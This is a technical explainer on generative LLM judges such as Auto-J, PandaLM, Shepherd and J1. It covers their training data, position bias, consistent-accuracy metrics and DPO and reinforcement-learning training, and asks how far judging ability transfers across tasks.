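# Generative judges for evaluating alignment, and whether critique ability transfers across tasks

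## What is a generative judge, and what could it mean for its ability to transfer?

A generative judge is a language model that evaluates other language models' responses in writing. It usually writes a critique explaining a response's faults and merits, and then gives a verdict on which of two responses is better, what score a response deserves, or whether it is correct. Developers use judges to compare models, pick the best of several responses to one question, and supply the reward signal when they train a new model.

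Such judges are needed because of the tasks people now give language models. Older metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, measure how much a model's text overlaps with a reference text written by a person. But a request for an email to one's family has no single reference text, and two good responses may share hardly a phrase. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a shift from traditional language-processing tasks towards requests of this kind, which are closer to everyday human needs. "Alignment" in the title means how well a response serves what people asked for and prefer, so the judge evaluates finished responses and does not look for hidden aims in the model that wrote them.

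Having people grade open-ended responses is slow and expensive. For *Shepherd* (2023), a specialist firm quoted Wang, Yu and colleagues $8 per example for expert-written critiques, and 1,317 examples passed their quality checks. Prompting a strong proprietary model to grade is cheaper. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That figure comes from chatbot conversations, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cautions that it does not establish reliability in every domain, under every rubric or at every level of risk.

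Li and colleagues add two practical objections. Every call to a proprietary model costs money, which adds up for a team that checks its own model often. The provider can also change the model, so that nobody can repeat the evaluation later. A small open model trained to judge avoids both problems, since anyone can run it and its weights don't change. Auto-J, the judge that Li and colleagues trained, is one such model, with 13 billion parameters.

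### The judge as a function

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the judge's task as a map:

$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \longrightarrow (C, \hat{V})$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two candidate responses, $C$ is the critique, and $\hat{V}$ is the judge's verdict, an estimate of the true verdict $V^*$. If the judge sees one response at a time, the map becomes $(Q, R) \rightarrow (C, \hat{V})$, where $\hat{V}$ is a score or a label. A critic is a model whose main output is $C$. The reader of the critique is often the actor, the model that wrote the response and may revise it.

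A scalar reward model has the same inputs and a much poorer output. Its builders take a language model, put a linear layer on top, and train it to return one number $r(Q, R)$ for each response. The usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, treats the gap between two numbers as a measure of how likely people are to prefer one response:

$$P(R_1 \text{ preferred to } R_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(Q,R_1) - r(Q,R_2))}}$$

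A scalar reward model is trained to widen the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses. It gives no reason for a score, so a person who doubts one has nothing to check. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) raises a second objection, which matters more for transfer. The underlying model learned what it knows by predicting the next word, and training it to predict scores instead can distort that knowledge and weaken the model on unfamiliar data. A generative judge still predicts words, and the survey cites evidence that such judges hold up better than scalar models outside their training data. This is a reason to hope for transfer, but the evidence compares two ways of building an evaluator and doesn't show how much a generative judge gains from its training as a judge.

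A general-purpose model with a suitable prompt takes the same inputs as a trained judge and produces the same kinds of output, including a critique. The only difference is that the trained judge has had further training on examples of judging.

### Two formats, and the order of the responses

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses. In one training example from *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the task is to give an example of qualitative data. One response offers customer feedback and the other a customer review. The verdict is a tie, with the explanation that both are correct and similar. In single-response scoring, the judge critiques and rates one response. In one Shepherd example, the question is how to make modelling clay from cornstarch and baking soda, and the response lists "baking power" as an ingredient. The critique marks this as wrong but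 suggests that the writer meant baking powder, although the question specified baking soda.

A judge comparing responses only has to order them, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* finds language models better suited to that than to absolute ratings. A judge scoring a single response needs a stable standard, so that a 6 means the same thing each time. But comparison introduces position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, which cannot arise when the judge sees one response alone.

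Li and colleagues measured how often a judge returned the same verdict after they swapped the order of the two responses. GPT-4 did so on 85.9% of pairs, ChatGPT on 62.4%, and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model, on 48.6%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the size of position bias at 5–15%, well below the roughly half of pairs on which LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's verdict changed. These are different quantities, because a verdict can also change when the responses are nearly equal and the judge has no clear preference.

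Swapping the order is the most common remedy, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026). Singh and colleagues build it into their measure, consistent accuracy, which credits the judge with a pair only when it names the better response in both orders:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \,\wedge\, \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\right]$$

$P$ is the set of test pairs, $\bar{x}$ is the pair $x$ with its responses swapped, and the bracket equals 1 when both verdicts are right and 0 otherwise.

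Requiring a judge to be right in both orders changes what counts as a poor score. A judge that guesses at random each time is right in both orders only 25% of the time. A judge that always picks the first response scores zero, although its plain accuracy would be about 50%. A judge that always picks the longer response scores 50% if length is unrelated to quality, because it picks the same response in both orders. So a rise from 25% to 50% may mean only that the judge's choices have become consistent. If a judge has 70% plain accuracy in each order, its consistent accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how often its errors fall on the same pairs. Figures from papers that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

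### The first trained evaluators

Three evaluators appeared between May and August 2023, all fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA models.

The first was SelFee (Ye, Jo and colleagues, 2023), a single model trained to write an answer, criticise it, and revise it until no further revision seemed necessary, all in one pass. ChatGPT wrote the answers, feedback and revisions in its 178,000 training examples. This is distillation, the training of one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. With GPT-4 grading responses to 80 test queries, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 101.4% of ChatGPT's score when forced to make at least three revisions, while the 13-billion version reached 98.2% without forced revisions. Ye and colleagues advised readers to treat the results with caution, and reported that the model fell short in mathematics, reasoning, factual accuracy and coding. The Shepherd team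 later tried SelFee on other models' responses and found that its feedback was vague and that it sometimes ignored the response and answered the question instead.

PandaLM was built for the narrower purpose of finding which of several training settings produced the better model. It compares two responses, briefly explains its choice and writes its own reference answer. The training labels came from GPT-3.5, and the team discarded every example where GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the responses were swapped, which left 300,000. On 999 pairs with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 59.3% accuracy, against 63.0% for GPT-3.5 and 66.5% for GPT-4. A variant trained only on verdicts, without reasons or reference answers, reached 47.3%. Always choosing the second response would have scored 47.2%, since it was the better one in 472 of the pairs, so the variant had apparently learned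 almost nothing. The team took the gap between the two versions as evidence that explanations help a model learn to judge. They may help, but the comparison cannot show how much they would add to a verdict-only judge that worked. PandaLM also cannot rate a single response, and its instructions came from Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, so few of them reflect real users' requests.

Shepherd critiques single responses rather than comparing them, and it was trained on feedback written by people. The team treated a post on Stack Exchange or one of 16 Reddit forums as the question, a comment as the answer and a reply to that comment as the critique. They kept replies that contained phrases such as "beg to differ" or that led the author to edit the answer. They then filtered by votes, so a reply that called an answer wrong had to have more votes than the answer. They added the expert-written critiques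 to this set. GPT-4 preferred Shepherd's critiques to those of rival models at average rates of 53% to 87%, while human graders rated it about equal to ChatGPT. The forum data was informal in tone and had no fixed criteria for different kinds of request.

### What "transfer" may mean

Each of these three models learned from a fixed set of questions and responses, in one format. Whether the skill carries over is several separate questions. Suppose a team trains a judge to say which of two algebra solutions is correct, using only solutions written by a single small model. The table lists what the team might try next.

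| Kind of transfer | Test for the algebra judge |
|---|---|
| To new questions | Pairs of solutions to algebra problems absent from the training data |
| To a new subject | Pairs of solutions to physics problems |
| To a new evaluation format | One algebra solution, with a request for a score from 1 to 10 |
| To a new criterion | The same pairs, but the judge must say which solution a beginner could follow |
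| To stronger models | Pairs written by a newer model, whose mistakes are rarer and better hidden |
| From verdicts to useful critiques | Whether the actor can repair a wrong solution after reading the critique |
| From critiquing to solving | Algebra problems that the judge must solve by itself |

In practice, these kinds of change occur together. Physics problems, for example, are both new questions and a new subject, so a low score on them does not show which change caused it. Singh and colleagues partly address this by separating changes in the questions from changes in the responses. They can keep the questions and replace the models that answer them, or keep the models and compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. Other changes are harder to separate. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on the tool calls of software agents, with verdicts of 1, 0.5 or 0 for calls that are structurally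 right, half right or wrong. For earlier judges trained to rate the quality of prose, the subject, the criterion and the format all change at once.

A judge can choose the better response in a new subject and still misidentify the error in the other one. Suppose the algebra judge is given a physics problem in which a 12-volt battery drives a current through resistors of 4 and 6 ohms in series. The first response adds the resistances to get 10 ohms and correctly gives the current as 1.2 amperes. The second wrongly applies the formula for parallel resistors, gets 2.4 ohms, and gives 5 amperes. The judge prefers the first response in both orders, so its verdict counts fully toward consistent accuracy. But the judge writes in its critique, "Response 2 contains an arithmetic error in the final division." The division is correct, since 12 divided by 2.4 is 5. An actor that follows the critique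 will redo the division, get 5 again, and keep the wrong answer.

Shepherd's grading instructions allow for this gap. On its seven-point scale, feedback that correctly calls an answer wrong but misses the important errors earns at most 5. A 6 requires pointing out the most important errors, and a 7 requires suggestions that someone can act on. Solving the problem, the last row of the table, is a larger step. A judge that sees both responses can notice that they disagree about the resistance and check that one point, while a solver has to produce the whole solution. Saunders and colleagues examined how the two abilities relate in a 2022 study of models that critique their own work.

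### Why the base model has to sit the same test

A trained judge that does well on physics may owe nothing to its training as a judge. The underlying model had read a great deal of physics before anyone showed it an algebra pair. Transfer is therefore a difference, measured on a task $T$ that the training data did not include:

$$\text{transfer}_T = \text{Acc}_T(\text{trained judge}) - \text{Acc}_T(\text{same model without judge training})$$

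If the trained judge scores 70% on physics and its base model scores 68%, the training raised the physics score by two points. If the base model scores 74%, the training lowered the score by four points, even if 70% is better than some other model's score. A comparison with GPT-4 is useful to a buyer, but it can't show whether the training helped on physics, because GPT-4 differs from the judge in size, data and much else.

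The control also needs careful interpretation, as the PandaLM experiments show. Untrained LLaMA-7B scored 12.1% on the human-labelled pairs, against 59.3% after training. Because the base model had trouble keeping to the required output format, the team took its verdict to be whichever of the three options it assigned the highest probability. Its score was still far below chance, and close to the 10.5% that a judge would get by calling everything a tie (105 of the 999 pairs were ties). When scoring PandaLM and the GPT models, the team counted contradictory verdicts as ties if swapping the order of the responses produced them. If it did the same here, the base model may have contradicted itself on most pairs. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised its score to 24.8%. At least part of the 47-point gap therefore came from learning what the task was, rather than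 how to find faults.

Those pairs resembled the training data. PandaLM was also tested on less similar pairs, but the team gave no score for untrained LLaMA on them. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 47.2% accuracy on pairs of responses to law-school admission questions, and 61.5% and 51.5% on two biomedical sets. The team compared these results with the 33% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 supplied the correct verdicts, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4. Untrained LLaMA did poorly on the general test, so training probably produced some real gain on these pairs too, but how much of the judging ability transferred to law and medicine is unknown. If the base model were a newer one that follows instructions and already judges passably when prompted, we could not infer even that there was a gain.

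## How was Auto-J trained, and what did its tests show?

Auto-J appeared in October 2023, two months after Shepherd. PandaLM and Shepherd each worked in one format, but Li and colleagues trained Auto-J to handle both, for requests ranging from song lyrics to legal documents. They used distillation, training it on judgments written by GPT-4. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), citing a study by Sun and colleagues, called Auto-J the best critique model apart from GPT-4. *Self-Judge* (2024) proposed a way to train a judge without any scores from GPT-4.

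### The training data

Li and colleagues defined 58 scenarios, such as planning, code generation and chitchat, and sorted them into eight groups. They then wrote 332 criteria by hand. A plan, for example, should be clear, feasible, creative and thorough, with a sound structure and layout. Planning also shares six general criteria with other scenarios, including "information richness", which encourages examples, citations and additional information.

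The pairs came from six public datasets in which people had compared two models' responses to the same question. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots, supplied 2,801 of the final 3,436 pairs. The team fine-tuned a classifier to sort mixed collections of questions into scenarios, and it classified 72.6% of its test questions correctly. At that rate, GPT-4 used criteria meant for another kind of request when judging about a quarter of the questions the classifier sorted.

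For each pair, the team gave GPT-4 the scenario's criteria, the question and both responses. They told it to name only the criteria that separated the two responses, add any other factors specific to the case, and then decide. They discarded every output whose verdict differed from the human label, and stopped collecting for a scenario once it had 100 judgments. Twenty-two scenarios reached that cap, but code simplification had only one example.

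This filter checks only the verdict, not the critique, so a judgment that picks the right response for a wrong reason stays in the data. The filter may also have removed many ties. Only 7% of the training pairs are labeled as ties, compared with 27% of the pairs in the later test. If GPT-4 seldom declared ties, most pairs that people had called ties would have failed the filter.

The other part of the data is 960 critiques of single responses. For these, GPT-4 did worse when its prompt included the criteria, because it stuck to them too closely. The team therefore had it write one critique with the criteria and one without, then merge the two in a third call and add a rating from 1 to 10.

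In one published example, a user asked for a plan for a five-day trip to France, and the response covered only four days. Both critiques mentioned the missing day. The one written without criteria added that travelling from Paris to the Riviera would take up much of Day 4. The one written with criteria added that the plan lacked a timeline, a budget and creativity. The merged critique includes all of these points and a rating of 5. The point about the Riviera is specific to this itinerary, while the complaints about budget and creativity would fit almost any travel plan.

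Human votes could not be used to filter these 960 judgments, because a vote between two responses doesn't measure how good either one is. GPT-4 was also instructed to identify only shortcomings, and it rated just 34 of the 960 responses 7 or higher. A model trained to imitate these judgments learns to find several faults in nearly every response.

### Two choices in the training format

GPT-4 was given the criteria when it wrote its pairwise judgments, but Auto-J's input contains only the question, the response or responses, and a short instruction. The team included the criteria in early experiments, and the resulting models often just paraphrased them. Without criteria to copy, a model can reproduce GPT-4's critique of a travel plan only by learning that plans need a timeline. Users therefore don't have to identify the scenario or supply criteria. Li and colleagues report that leaving the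 criteria out greatly improved the model's generality, though they give no figures. One drawback is that Auto-J was not trained to apply criteria that a user writes.

The other choice addresses position bias. Each pair appears twice in the training data, the second time with the responses swapped and the labels "Response 1" and "Response 2" exchanged throughout the judgment. A model that always prefers the first response will be wrong on one copy of every pair with a clear winner, so position can't help predict the verdict. The team also duplicated the single-response examples to keep the two formats in balance.

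Auto-J's base model was LLaMA-2-13B-chat. Training took five passes through the data, or 675 updates, on eight GPUs. The model learned only from the text of the judgments.

### Choosing between two responses

The pairwise test has 1,392 pairs, 24 from each scenario. Most come from the same datasets as the training data, but no test pair was used in training. Where a scenario had too few labelled pairs, the team generated new responses and labelled them by hand. The test measures agreement with people as consistent accuracy and allows ties as verdicts, so a judge that always declared a tie would score 27%.

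The last column of the table divides agreement by consistency, which gives the share of correct verdicts among the pairs where the judge's verdict did not change.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same verdict in both orders | Correct when the verdict was stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 85.9% | 73% |
| Auto-J | 55.0% | 83.4% | 66% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | 46.1% | 69.9% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 42.7% | 62.4% | 68% |
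| PandaLM | 38.9% | 66.8% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | 29.8% | 48.6% | 61% |

Auto-J agreed with people 25 points more often than LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the model it was trained from. Much of that gain came from more consistent verdicts. The untrained model was right 61% of the time when its verdict was stable, only five points below Auto-J, and ChatGPT did slightly better than Auto-J by the same measure. This measure favors less consistent judges, because the pairs on which they give stable verdicts are probably easier. Training may therefore have improved Auto-J's judgment by more than five points, but the 25-point gain clearly overstates the improvement. The untrained model was also given a different prompt.

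Auto-J's agreement ranged from 38.9% on exam questions to 61.7% on functional writing, such as job applications and emails. Li and colleagues write that Auto-J beat every rival except GPT-4 in every group, but their table shows it just behind ChatGPT on exam questions. Of 72 pairs, Auto-J judged 28 correctly, ChatGPT 29 and GPT-4 37. Judging an exam answer usually requires knowing the right one. According to the notes Li and colleagues published with their code, GPT-4 solved such questions itself before judging them for the training data. But the output format Auto-J learned has room only for the deciding factors and a verdict, so it doesn't work through the problem first.

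The scores for some other groups are less certain, because two versions of the paper disagree. Auto-J's score on code is 47.5% in the preprint of December 2023 and 59.2% in the conference version, a difference of 14 pairs out of 120. The overall score is nearly the same, at 55.0% in the preprint and 54.8% in the conference version, and the preprint's discussion of its ablations still uses 54.8%. The notes with the code mention a small change in how the team extracted verdicts from the judges' text. That could easily explain the overall difference of 0.2 points, but it explains the difference on code less convincingly.

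The pairwise test also counts a judgment as a complete success when the verdict is right but some of the reasons are poor, as in one of the paper's showcase examples. A user wants an email telling the family about flights booked for Thanksgiving. People preferred the second of two drafts, a relaxed note that asks what to bring. Auto-J and GPT-4 also chose it, while five other models chose the first. Auto-J rightly credits the second draft with asking about meals and activities. But it also says this draft gives more detail, "such as the arrival and departure dates", when both drafts give the dates. It calls the first draft more formal and serious, although that draft's subject line begins "Exciting News".

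### Did explanations make the verdicts better?

To test what the explanations contributed, the team trained a variant on the same pairs to output only the verdict. It reached 55.0%, the same as Auto-J, and a scalar reward model trained on those pairs reached 54.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that writing explanations and handling two formats did not reduce Auto-J's accuracy. That is a fair reading, and it matters to anyone who wants to check a verdict. But learning to write critiques also brought no visible gain in picking the better response, even though Auto-J writes its reasons before its verdict and could have used them to decide.

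PandaLM's experiment had suggested that explanations help, but its verdict-only version had barely learned the task, whereas Auto-J's verdict-only version learned it as well as the full model did. With 1,392 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points, so explanations could still help slightly.

Other evaluators scored close to the same level. Four scalar reward models from other developers, none trained on Auto-J's data, agreed with people on 51% to 54% of the pairs in the comparison published by Li and colleagues. These figures may be slightly high, since the team counted small score gaps as ties and chose the cutoff that gave each model its best result. Scalar models also can't lose points to position bias. The team later trained a smaller, 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J on the original data and a Chinese translation, and it reached 53.5% on the English pairs.

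### Writing critiques

The critique test uses 232 responses, four from each scenario. Most were the response that people had liked less in a pair. For each response, a grader saw Auto-J's critique beside a rival's and chose the better one, or neither. The grading instructions listed correctness, comprehensiveness and specificity as criteria. GPT-4 graded every comparison, and so did a group of four graduate students. The table gives Auto-J's wins, ties and losses.

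| Rival critic | Graded by GPT-4 | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 / 2 / 104 | 107 / 41 / 84 |
| ChatGPT | 171 / 5 / 56 | 117 / 72 / 43 |
| Vicuna-13B | 180 / 1 / 51 | 160 / 48 / 24 |
| WizardLM-13B | 187 / 7 / 38 | 130 / 74 / 28 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | 196 / 2 / 34 | 114 / 80 / 38 |
| SelFee | 218 / 1 / 13 | 182 / 28 / 22 |

Auto-J won more often than it lost against every rival, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the grader. Against its own base model, it won 84% of the comparisons when GPT-4 graded and 49% when people did, with people judging a third of the comparisons to be ties. Li and colleagues suggest that because Auto-J's critiques have a clearer structure and are easier to read, GPT-4 may pay less attention to their content, while people read more carefully and notice when two critiques are about equally good. If they are right, GPT-4's grades partly measure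 presentation. The same doubt applies to any other comparison of critiques that GPT-4 grades, and researchers later developed stricter methods.

Auto-J's lead over GPT-4 is also uncertain. Human graders preferred its critiques in 107 comparisons and GPT-4's in 84, but if the two critics were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. The lead comes entirely from functional writing and general communication, where Auto-J won 62 comparisons and lost 17. In the other six groups combined, it won 45 and lost 67. The graders preferred GPT-4's critiques on exam questions, code and creative writing, among others.

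Auto-J may have been able to match GPT-4, its teacher, because GPT-4 followed a longer procedure for the training data than in the test. For the training data, GPT-4 wrote two critiques of each response that listed only shortcomings, using criteria for one of them, and then merged the two. Auto-J learned to imitate these merged critiques. In the test, GPT-4 wrote a single critique from Auto-J's short prompt, which had no criteria and no instruction to leave out praise.

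### A well-organised critique that is wrong

Li and colleagues illustrate the critique test with a question about the best way to grill salmon. The instructions in the response are to preheat the grill to medium-high, oil and season the fish, and cook it skin-side down for 5–7 minutes, until the skin is crisp and the fish "flakes easily with a fork". The fish is then turned and cooked for another 3–4 minutes.

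A main shortcoming listed in Auto-J's critique is "the absence of specific temperatures or cooking times". The complaint about temperature is fair, since "medium-high" is vague, but the response does give two cooking times, and the critique later quotes both. According to the critique, the response also lacks detailed information on how to tell when the salmon is cooked, although it includes a fork test for this. The word "detailed" could be defended because the response gives no internal temperature, but anyone who read only the critique would conclude that the recipe had no test for doneness.

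Other complaints seem to come from the hidden criteria. The critique faults the response for not citing credible sources and not asking about the user's grill and experience. The general criteria for planning encourage citations, but they require clarifying questions only when the user's intention is unclear, and here it is surely clear. Auto-J appears to have learned to expect clarifying questions without learning this condition, which is a risk when a model has to infer a rule from examples.

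GPT-4's critique of the same response is shorter and more accurate. It notes that the response does explain how to tell when the fish is done, and suggests adding advice on choosing the salmon and some side dishes. The human grader still preferred Auto-J's critique, which Li and colleagues present as a success. They say it shows more awareness of the user as a novice cook, but the question doesn't mention how experienced the user is.

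So a clear structure and a long list of points may sway both people and GPT-4. The grading question could encourage this, because it asks for one overall choice based on three qualities, and two of them, comprehensiveness and specificity, favour longer critiques. Graders did not have to check each claim in a critique against the response. In this example, an actor that followed Auto-J's advice would add cooking times and a test for doneness that its recipe already contained.

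LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the model before training, made the same oversight. It wrote that the user might want to know how to tell when the salmon is done. In this case, training made the critique fuller and better organised but did not correct the oversight.

### Rating single responses

The team tested Auto-J's ratings with best-of-N selection. A model writes N responses to a question, the judge rates each one, and GPT-4 grades the highest-rated response. A more reliable judge should pick responses that earn higher grades, and those grades should rise more as N grows. The test had 116 questions, and two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna, each wrote 32 responses to every question.

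When Auto-J chose from all 32 responses, its picks averaged 8.34 for LLaMA-2-Chat and 7.97 for Vicuna. Its untrained base model's picks averaged 8.16 and 7.07. The best rival for each set scored 8.25 and 7.66, so Auto-J led slightly for LLaMA-2-Chat and by somewhat more for Vicuna. The scalar reward model from the ablation did about as well as Auto-J, scoring 8.42 and 7.94.

Auto-J's lead was clearer in how closely its ratings followed GPT-4's. Across 1,993 responses, the correlation was 0.57, against 0.39 for the scalar model and 0.16 for the untrained base model. Much of the gap between Auto-J and the scalar model probably comes from their training objectives. The scalar model learns only from the difference between its scores for two responses to the same question, so its scores for different questions need not share a common scale. Auto-J was trained to imitate GPT-4's own ratings, of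 which it had 960.

That also limits what the correlation can show. Auto-J learned to rate responses from GPT-4, and its ratings were then compared with GPT-4's, so copying GPT-4's mistakes raises the correlation, as does copying its good judgments. One of the selection examples shows what such a mistake can look like. A user says a former partner is claiming a share of a house that the user bought alone. The response Auto-J picked from 32 candidates refers to "the house you purchased together", yet Auto-J rated it 6 and GPT-4 rated it 9.

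Auto-J's ratings followed GPT-4's even more closely when averaged over many responses. On AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, they put 53 open models in almost the same order as GPT-4 did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one response to the next, so a judge can rank models well while misjudging many individual responses. But it doesn't cancel a constant preference for one model's style. Auto-J's own base model, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, rose furthest, from 17th in GPT-4's ranking to 10th in Auto-J's, though one such case could easily be chance.

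### Scenarios left out of training

Li and colleagues tested transfer directly in only one experiment, which is in an appendix to the conference version. They retrained Auto-J without some scenarios and then tested it on those scenarios.

When the researchers removed one scenario from each of the eight groups in the training data, agreement with people on those scenarios was 55.7%, against 56.8% for the full model, a difference of about two pairs. They also removed all eleven scenarios in the NLP tasks group, which includes translation, ranking and data analysis. Agreement on that group fell from 57.6% to 54.9%, or about seven pairs out of 264. The base model, without judge training, scored 31.8% on the same group. Judge training on other scenarios therefore raised the score by 23 points, and including examples from the group itself added less than three more.

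This is good evidence that something transferred, but part of the 23 points must come from learning to give consistent verdicts in the right format, which any scenario can teach. The test also changes little besides the subject, since the questions come largely from the same datasets and the human labels were collected in the same ways. Some questions of the removed kinds probably also stayed in the training data, because the classifier that sorted them got about a quarter of its test questions wrong.

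The critiques also did no worse when the NLP group was left out of training. With GPT-4 as the grader, the model trained without that group wrote better critiques than ChatGPT for 38 of 44 responses from the group, and the full model did so for 35. But if GPT-4 does reward a clear structure, the model could have learned that structure from any of the remaining scenarios without getting better at finding faults in a translation.

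## How are judges trained to reach correct verdicts?

Auto-J learned by imitating GPT-4 judgments whose verdicts agreed with human labels. Developers still use this method and have since added two others. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a judge learns from pairs of judgments of the same item, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong one. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgments and receives a reward for each correct verdict. Imitation discards wrong judgments, but both newer methods use them in training.

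### Imitating a teacher's judgments

Let $x$ be an item to judge, made up of a question and two responses. Let $j$ be a teacher's judgment of it, a sequence of tokens $j_1, \dots, j_T$ (words or parts of words). Imitation adjusts the judge $\pi_\theta$ to make the teacher's text more likely, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(j_t \mid x, j_{<t})$$

This loss weights every token equally, so in a 300-token judgment, the token that names the winner counts no more than any token in the critique.

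Prometheus, a judge from Kim and colleagues, also learned to imitate GPT-4's feedback and scores. Its input includes a scoring rubric, so unlike Auto-J, it can apply a new criterion written by the user.

Judgments with critiques are scarce, but datasets that record only which response people preferred are plentiful. In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) varied the share of this verdict-only data in the training mixture for a 7-billion-parameter judge. They tested the judge on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs and requires only a choice, and on their own JudgerBench, which also requires judgments in set formats. As the verdict-only share rose from 25% to 66%, the RewardBench score climbed from 0.810 to 0.831 and the JudgerBench score from 0.633 to 0.697. At 83%, RewardBench stood at 0.834, but JudgerBench had fallen to 0.438 because the judge's output had become simplistic,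 like that of a scalar reward model. Choosing by RewardBench alone would have selected this mixture, the worst of the six. Cao and colleagues settled on three parts verdict-only data, one part critiques and one part general instructions, about 900,000 examples in all.

A teacher can write better judgments if it has information that the student will not get. In *Self-Judge*, a model grades its own responses using a reference answer, then learns to give similar scores without it. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to justify the known label, and used 8,700 of the resulting examples in the first stage of training. This guarantees the right verdict, but a teacher that already knows the answer may give reasons that merely fit it.

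Some methods, such as Self-Taught Evaluators (2024), need no stronger teacher. A model alters a user's request and answers the altered version. For example, a request for a five-day plan for France might become one for five days in Spain with children. The new answer may read well, but it answers the original request poorly, so it can be labelled worse than an answer to the original without any human vote. The model then judges many such pairs and is trained to imitate its judgments that reached the right verdict. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 90.2% on RewardBench in tests by Chen and colleagues. The method's weakness is that the worse answers mostly fail by addressing a slightly different question, and responses can also fail in other ways.

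### Learning from a right and a wrong judgment

DPO starts from two judgments of one item: $j^+$, which has the right verdict, and $j^-$, which has the wrong one. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of $j^+$ by 2 and lowers that of $j^-$ by 3, the loss drops to 0.474 with $\beta = 0.1$. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, so it can also fall when both judgments become less likely, provided the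 log-probability of the wrong one falls further.

Pan and colleagues describe DPO as stable and light on compute, but dependent on a fixed set of preference pairs. As the judge improves, it stops making the mistakes in those pairs and may start making others that the data doesn't contain. EvalPlanner, a 2025 judge from Saha and colleagues, went through two rounds of DPO and serves as the control for one of the reinforcement-learning judges.

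### Rewarding the judge's own reasoning

Reinforcement learning avoids stale data by training on judgments that the current model has just written. The judges described here mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several judgments of one item and compares each with the rest of its group. If judgment $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

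Suppose the model writes 8 judgments. Three reach the right verdict and earn a reward of 1, and the other five earn 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct judgment has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has about −0.77. Training makes every token of the correct judgments more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If only one judgment were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 8 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item.

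The full objective also penalises the judge for drifting from its starting point:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{j \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,j)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the reward, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the judge's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. RM-R1 uses rewards of +1 and −1, while some other judges use 1 and 0. The advantages are the same either way, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.29 and −0.77 in both cases.

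Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the cleanest comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning, because they trained J1 on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner. About 17,000 pairs use real chat requests, and the worse response in each was written for an altered version of the request, as in Self-Taught Evaluators. The other 5,000 are mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. J1 sees each pair in both orders within one training batch, and it receives one of its rewards only if both verdicts are right, which discourages position bias. The team also trained a version that scores one response at a time, using the same pairs and a reward of 1 whenever the better response got the higher score.

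The table gives accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter judges and for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model J1 was trained from. For the last two tests, it gives consistent accuracy.

| Test | Untrained Llama | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
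| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2% | 65.4% | 69.3% |

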